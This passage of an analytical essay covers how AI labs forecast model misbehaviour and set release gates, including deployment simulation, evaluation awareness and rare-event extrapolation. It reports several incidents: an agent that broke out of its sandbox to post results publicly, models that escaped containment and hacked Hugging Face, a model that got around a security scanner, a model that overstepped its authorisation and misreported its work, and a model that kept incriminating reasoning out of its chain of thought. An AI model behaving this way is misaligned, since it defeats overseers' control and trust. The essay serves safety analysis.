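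Tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, databases and websites that have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on coding tasks by OpenAI staff, a judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had no extra information. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when that model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool calls and read-only network access.

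This version of the method has had one informal success. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that it saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company, but it gives no figures for the comparison. The forecast was also easier than one made from the old model's conversations alone, because some of the simulated tasks came from staff use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

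### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make any gate based on tests unreliable, because a good result may not carry over to real use.

Williams and colleagues used several methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised when it was being tested. They showed conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

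| Conversations | Classed as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional evals | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier relied mainly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Real conversations mostly lack these clues because users wanted help with something. The exceptions came mainly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognising a test also matters more for some purposes than others. The classifier identified nearly every mathematics competition problem as a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in only 1.5 percent of them, and it has little reason to solve such problems differently when tested. It reasoned about oversight in 62 to 76 percent of tests of whether it would cheat or scheme.

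Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the gap between the simulation and the original traffic may reflect differences between models rather than an unconvincing simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from Astra behaving better when it recognised a test.

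That check only works if the model writes its suspicions down. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which many of the deception graders depend on. If a model stopped recording its intentions, both the forecast and the rate measured after release could fall without any change in behaviour, and they would still agree because the same grader produces both. For the same reason, a forecast can appear accurate even when the AI judge is biased.

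### What the audit could have missed

The third step is to look for faults that nobody has thought to count, which no fixed set of evals can do. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their audit would have caught it before release. It is the only new fault they know of in ChatGPT over the period, and it was fairly common, so this is limited evidence about how sensitive the audit is.

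The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new faults. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any fault that appeared at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 replies. A fault that occurred in 0.00286 percent of replies would appear 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown faults, so the total chance of missing one was at most 5 percent, and they could rule out new faults more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. In a service that sends a billion replies a day, a fault just below that limit would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

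### Forecasts that others can check

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy, before counting other safeguards, and called the method experimental. Unlike a good score on difficult prompts, a forecast like this is a claim about real use that later data could refute.

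OpenAI did not complete the check. In the next system card, for GPT-5.6, it said that it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates to be feasible, and that it would prioritize such checks in future. The new forecast for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000, 85 percent lower than in the previous card. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new procedure, it found no significant difference in that category, so the fall must come mostly from the change in measurement. OpenAI could keep such comparisons possible by running the old graders once more on the new traffic, even after it has adopted better ones.

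OpenAI still does all the measuring itself, using private data. To see what outsiders could do without that data, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64 percent of the time. An outside auditor could use this method to question a surprising claim, but it is too imprecise to verify a small improvement.

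### From a small test to rare behaviour

Deployment simulation cannot reliably measure misbehaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

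Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model would give the dangerous output if someone sent the same query again. An ordinary test records whether the model's answer to each query was safe, but a model that refuses a request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. A test without failures puts only an upper bound on the failure rate, while elicitation probabilities also show how close the worst queries came to producing the dangerous output.

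The method converts each probability *p* into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as *p* rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit *a* (which is negative) and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to find the score that only one query in *n* would exceed:

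$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one in a hundred each have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 percent, and the single worst query has a probability of 1 percent. A line through those two points gives the following forecasts.

| Worst query in | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
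| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

Risk can also build up across many queries when none of them is likely to produce the output. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the risk from the worst of up to 90,000 others. With 900 requests, 86 percent of the forecasts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten. Overestimates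 are the better kind of error because they may delay a release needlessly, while underestimates give false reassurance.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers repeatedly and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts were correct in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

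The forecasts depend on the test queries and the later ones coming from the same source. In the experiments they did, because one model wrote all the queries and the simulated "deployment" used those left over from the test. Real attackers study what fails and try something else, and the highest scores in the old test are then a poor guide to the new requests. The line must also stay straight well beyond the data. The experiments extended it by at most a factor of a thousand, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extending it by a factor of a million. Unlike OpenAI, Jones and colleagues did not check any forecast against live use.

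Each method could improve the other. Real conversations would supply more realistic queries for the extrapolation. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Neither step would help forecast a failure that occurs only when people use the model in a new way.

### Outputs and harm

Both methods predict how often a model will produce certain outputs soon after release. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's actual rates between 7 and 21 days after launch. The method might well have helped in April 2025, when the flattery in the GPT-4o update appeared in ordinary replies, if the graders or the audit had treated flattery as a fault.

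The test is less suited to harm that builds up over a long conversation. Each simulated reply continues a conversation that the old model helped to write, so the test cannot show how the new model would have influenced the user over fifty exchanges. OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve its estimates of how many replies the graders would flag, but those estimates did not measure how users fared.

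The category closest to this kind of harm is emotional reliance, which counts replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly below GPT-5.2's actual rate of 12.6, but GPT-5.4's actual rate was 32.1. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown how many people became dependent or whether they were worse off a year later. To learn whether a rise in such replies predicts a decline in users' wellbeing, OpenAI would have to follow users through many releases. This study covers only four models, which gives three changes from one model to the next.

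## Frontier models: early evidence about rare and severe harm

OpenAI's forecasts work for misbehaviour that happens often enough to be counted. Developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, also worry about harms that may happen once or never, such as a crippling cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. They have to decide on each stage of a release without having seen the outcome they fear.

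### Learning through release

OpenAI first tried to learn about misuse through staged release in 2019, with the language model GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to produce spam or fake news. In February it published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs that people were planning or attempting misuse, and outside researchers tested whether readers believed the model's text. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

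The absence of reported misuse was fair evidence that nobody was running a large, open campaign with the smaller versions of GPT-2. It could not rule out a careful propagandist, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi looks back on GPT-2 as harmless but still considers the original concern reasonable.

OpenAI still argues, as it did after the GPT-4o rollback, that release should be gradual because evals cannot catch everything. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that test conditions never perfectly match real use. It recommends that developers start with limited, closely monitored access, pause when something goes wrong, build new evals from the failure, and widen access only after testing the fix. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that public use shows society what the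 models can do and lets more people defend against misuse. On this view, many small increases in ability are safer than one large jump.

OpenAI's main example is a model designed to work alone for long periods, which its staff began using in 2026. On one task, they told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, blocked this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the results. OpenAI paused access, wrote evaluations based on this and other failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single steps.

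OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity and then restored limited access. The episode supports the case for gradual release where failures are visible and mild enough to repair. But the replay tested the safeguards on failures they had been built to catch, so it is weaker evidence about new ones. The safeguards were also added only after the first failure, which would have been too late if that failure had been irreversible.

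### What opens the next stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model advances. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives more detail on internal use.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | Evidence that counts before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, with no live internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring | Aligned behaviour in tests; how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour |
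| Internal use | Staff projects, with access to company code, messages and more of the internet | Alignment, system controls and live monitoring | Whether the model stays within its task and reports its work accurately; failures seen in use |
| External release | Products for the public and organisations | Alignment and system controls | Monitoring continues |

The reviewers use judgement rather than a score to assess whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists lessons from other deployed models among its sources, so OpenAI draws on one model's record when deciding whether to release the next.

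OpenAI's leaders want shared standards that would require every developer to prove its safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set capability level. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would define these levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evals. Developers can measure perplexity early and with few resources. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ greatly in capability, and a limit based mainly on perplexity could let the more dangerous one through.

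Anthropic used a different sequence for Mythos, a model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws. Anthropic's staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026. In April, the company gave a preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei says the company made models of this class generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He considers the delay a costly sacrifice that gave many companies time to secure their systems.

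Anthropic restricted Mythos because of an ability the model had already demonstrated, so it didn't need to wait for attacks to know there was a risk. It moved to the next stage once the safeguards were ready. The benefit of the delay is hard to measure because nobody can observe the attacks that an immediate release would have caused, but repairing flaws before attackers find them plausibly helps.

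AI Futures Notes argues, while acknowledging uncertainty, that it would have been better for Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training it. During the delay, Anthropic's staff could use the model to develop its successors, and outsiders had less chance to understand or respond to what was coming. AI Futures Notes accepts that waiting reduces misuse in the short term, but recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows internal use and development. Anyone mainly worried about attacks in the next few months has good reason to prefer Anthropic's choice.

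### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model overstepped its authorisation and misreported its work, which shows that evidence of such behaviour can stop a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between a model's usefulness when it keeps going past obstacles and the risk that it may more readily overstep its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so a release gate based only on completed tasks could have favoured releasing it.

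We can't tell how much harm OpenAI prevented by halting the rollout, because an unreleased model has no record of public use. A product team that rejects changes based on evals alone has the same problem. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supports the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but notes that we can't tell from the published information how likely this model was to cause harm.

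Baronchelli also warns that tests of single agents may not predict how agents behave in groups. In the same collection, Fazl Barez of Oxford University says that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not remove the cause of the problem. OpenAI would need to show that any improvement holds on tasks it had not used to find or correct the problem.

### Harm before the first public stage

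During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, along with a more capable unreleased model. The public had access to neither, so a safety check just before public release would have come too late.

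METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had warned of this kind of problem eighteen months earlier. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with products such as cars and toys, where testing before sale makes sense because the main risk is to the customer. A powerful model can harm outsiders before the company releases it, if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues an unintended aim.

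The GitHub episode had warned OpenAI that a new model might work persistently to get out of a sandbox, which the existing evals had not captured. OpenAI described the episode publicly on 20 July, a day before it disclosed the break-in, but the episode had happened at least ten weeks earlier. OpenAI had responded by improving the model and the monitoring of its internal use, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks since. But the break-in happened during an eval. OpenAI now says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

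METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* made a wider assessment, covering the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment window closed on 16 March, so it could not establish how models developed later would behave, and it was already out of date by July.

Better containment has not ended the problem at OpenAI. On 20 September a model in training used a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI says it can now halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command, which limits the damage if someone notices in time.

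Public records of such incidents may be incomplete. California's law on frontier models requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for their methods. Transformer quotes a specialist who believes that even the Hugging Face break-in would not have been reportable under that law or similar ones in New York and Illinois. If that is right, a regulator could have no incident reports from a company whose models had carried out an attack.

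A company can also miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while preparing transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

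In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, as "very low". The January incident had already happened, but nobody had found it. A lack of known incidents is evidence of safety only to the extent that someone has searched well for them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions another gap, in the filters against chemical and biological misuse, which went unnoticed for eleven months.

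### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable unreleased system that Anthropic's staff were using heavily.

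Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on several claims. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without detection. It also judges that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It supports this last claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to produce bad behaviour through training, and direct tests of the new models. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

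Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples left out of the public report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

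Those who agree on the rating therefore still disagree about what justifies it. If good alignment were keeping the risk low, it might also do so in a more capable model trained in a similar way. But any protection that comes from the models' limited abilities disappears as they improve.

METR described the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Even so, a veto can affect which reviews the public sees. This review is unlikely to have been softened much, given how critical it is.

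### A clean record and a more capable successor

A simple calculation shows why the basis for a low rating matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has harmful aims that nobody has noticed. If it does, there is a 1 percent chance that it is capable enough to attempt a catastrophe during a year of use, and a 30 percent chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk for the year is

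$$0.10 \times 0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.0003,$$

or 0.03 percent. The year passes without a catastrophe. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the model has harmful aims falls only from 10 to 9.97 percent. A model with harmful aims would almost certainly have had a clean year too, because it was too weak to do much.

Now suppose its successor has the same chance of harmful aims and the same safeguards, but a 50 percent chance of being capable enough. The risk is

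$$0.0997 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 \approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percent, about fifty times as high. Anyone who used the first year's record to predict the second would have missed nearly all of the risk. The comparability assumption has failed because the new system can do things that the old one could not.

Developers can learn more from small failures than this example allows. A model with harmful aims might lie in ordinary tasks or make clumsy attempts to avoid monitoring long before it could cause a catastrophe. If thorough searches find few such signs, the estimate should fall by much more than 0.03 percentage points. But a model that recognizes it is being tested can behave better than it does in use, and a more capable model may hide its failures better. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities in its report, and adds that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models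 grow.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic considered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low, and argued that the same assessment applied to future models within a stated scope. Defining a scope is the right approach because readers then know when the earlier evidence no longer applies, but it works only if the company can tell when a new model falls outside that scope.

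### Waiting for harm or testing for ability

A period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about rare events even if the model never changed. If a catastrophe happened once every ten years on average, about 97.5 percent of three-month periods would pass without one. By the rule of three, it would take thirty years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one every ten years. Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months, and the models usually change in between.

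Attackers may also need months to learn what a model can do and combine it with other tools, so attacks can rise sharply after a calm first month. Some models may learn as well. The long-running OpenAI model detected that a security scanner had blocked it, and then found a way around the scanner. The chance of getting past a safeguard can therefore change after failed attempts.

Developers can test in days whether a model lacks a particular skill, without waiting for long-run outcomes. If breaking into a well-defended system requires a skill the model doesn't have, the model cannot break in by that route, whatever its aims and however many people use it. Unlike user satisfaction or tumour shrinkage, the absence of a necessary ability is logically connected to the outcome, so researchers don't have to estimate the connection from past disasters. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models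 was low mainly because of this kind of argument.

A model's failure on a test of a dangerous ability is good evidence against harm only if testers bring out its full ability, including with better tools, more time and its safeguards removed, and think of every important route to the harm. Testing one copy of a model gives false reassurance if ten copies can together do what one cannot. Success on the test is much less informative about harm than failure, because an attacker may never use a capable model, or the model may refuse to help.

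It is also getting harder to show through testing that a model lacks an ability. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based evals of whether its models can automate AI research have become saturated, meaning that the models score too well for the tests to measure the limits of their ability. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. METR (2026) had already found in May that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

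METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from mid-July models was low. But METR, which had much more access to internal data for this review, finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress, the point at which it expected the risk might start to matter. An early warning threshold is much less useful if reviewers cannot tell until months later whether it has been crossed.

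Such results go out of date sooner as development speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. If models improve twice as fast, the margin between their current capabilities and dangerous ones closes in half the time. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so some margin remained.

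OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Models with "Critical" capability, which could create new routes, also need safeguards during development. In August 2026 the company decided that its Astra system might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, paused some training and began to rewrite the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Once a model may have a dangerous ability, the case for using it has to rest on safeguards and alignment, which are harder to test than the ability itself.

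In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's advice that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company recommends measuring whether a model's answers make harm more likely, and testing long conversations in which a user gradually asks for more. Both would bring the early metric closer to the outcome, although testers would still have to guess which users and situations matter.

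### A minimum testing period before internal use

METR's 2025 article recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. One way to enforce this would be a minimum testing period, during which only a small team could run a new model. Existing guidance on external testing suggests how long that period could be. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives a similar figure for substantially new systems.

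Current practice can come close to that. METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its public release, and actively evaluated it for three of those weeks. This was apparently the longest documented period of outside access to a recent model. The proposal would schedule a similar period earlier, before staff across the company could give the model access to code, messages and research systems. The US executive order's 30 days of government access come before release to other partners, so they do not provide this earlier access.

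In 20 business days, testers could run thousands of tasks in parallel, try to break the containment and read a sample of the results. If they gave a model tasks lasting hours, they would probably find out whether it was as persistent as the one that posted to GitHub. More computers would not help them observe changes that take longer to develop, such as how attackers adapt or how staff behave once they trust the model.

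The main drawback is delay. For a company that develops a new frontier model every two months, four weeks would take up about half of each cycle unless testing could overlap with training. Competitors that did not wait would get ahead, and OpenAI complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Useful research, including safety research, would also start later. But companies have accepted pauses of roughly this length. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training and evaluation for 11 days, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks.

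A waiting period would also postpone some of the best evidence. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's faults through limited internal use, after its evals had missed them. AI Futures Notes accepts that internal use can help a company assess alignment, but would prefer it to start with lower-stakes work than AI research. A rule could let a small group use the model on ordinary tasks during the testing period, under close monitoring. Such a rule would delay internal and public use together, so it would also avoid much of the widening gap that AI Futures Notes objects to.

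Testing has its own risks. The Hugging Face break-in and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during evals, several of them with safeguards deliberately removed to reveal what the models could do. Anthropic has since temporarily stopped many evals that give models internet access. A longer testing period would mean more of these tests, so regulators would have to require secure containment before testing begins. They would also have to decide which updates restart the testing period, because a model changes continually during training. A rise in measured ability would be a better reason to restart it than a new version number, if the evals can still detect one.
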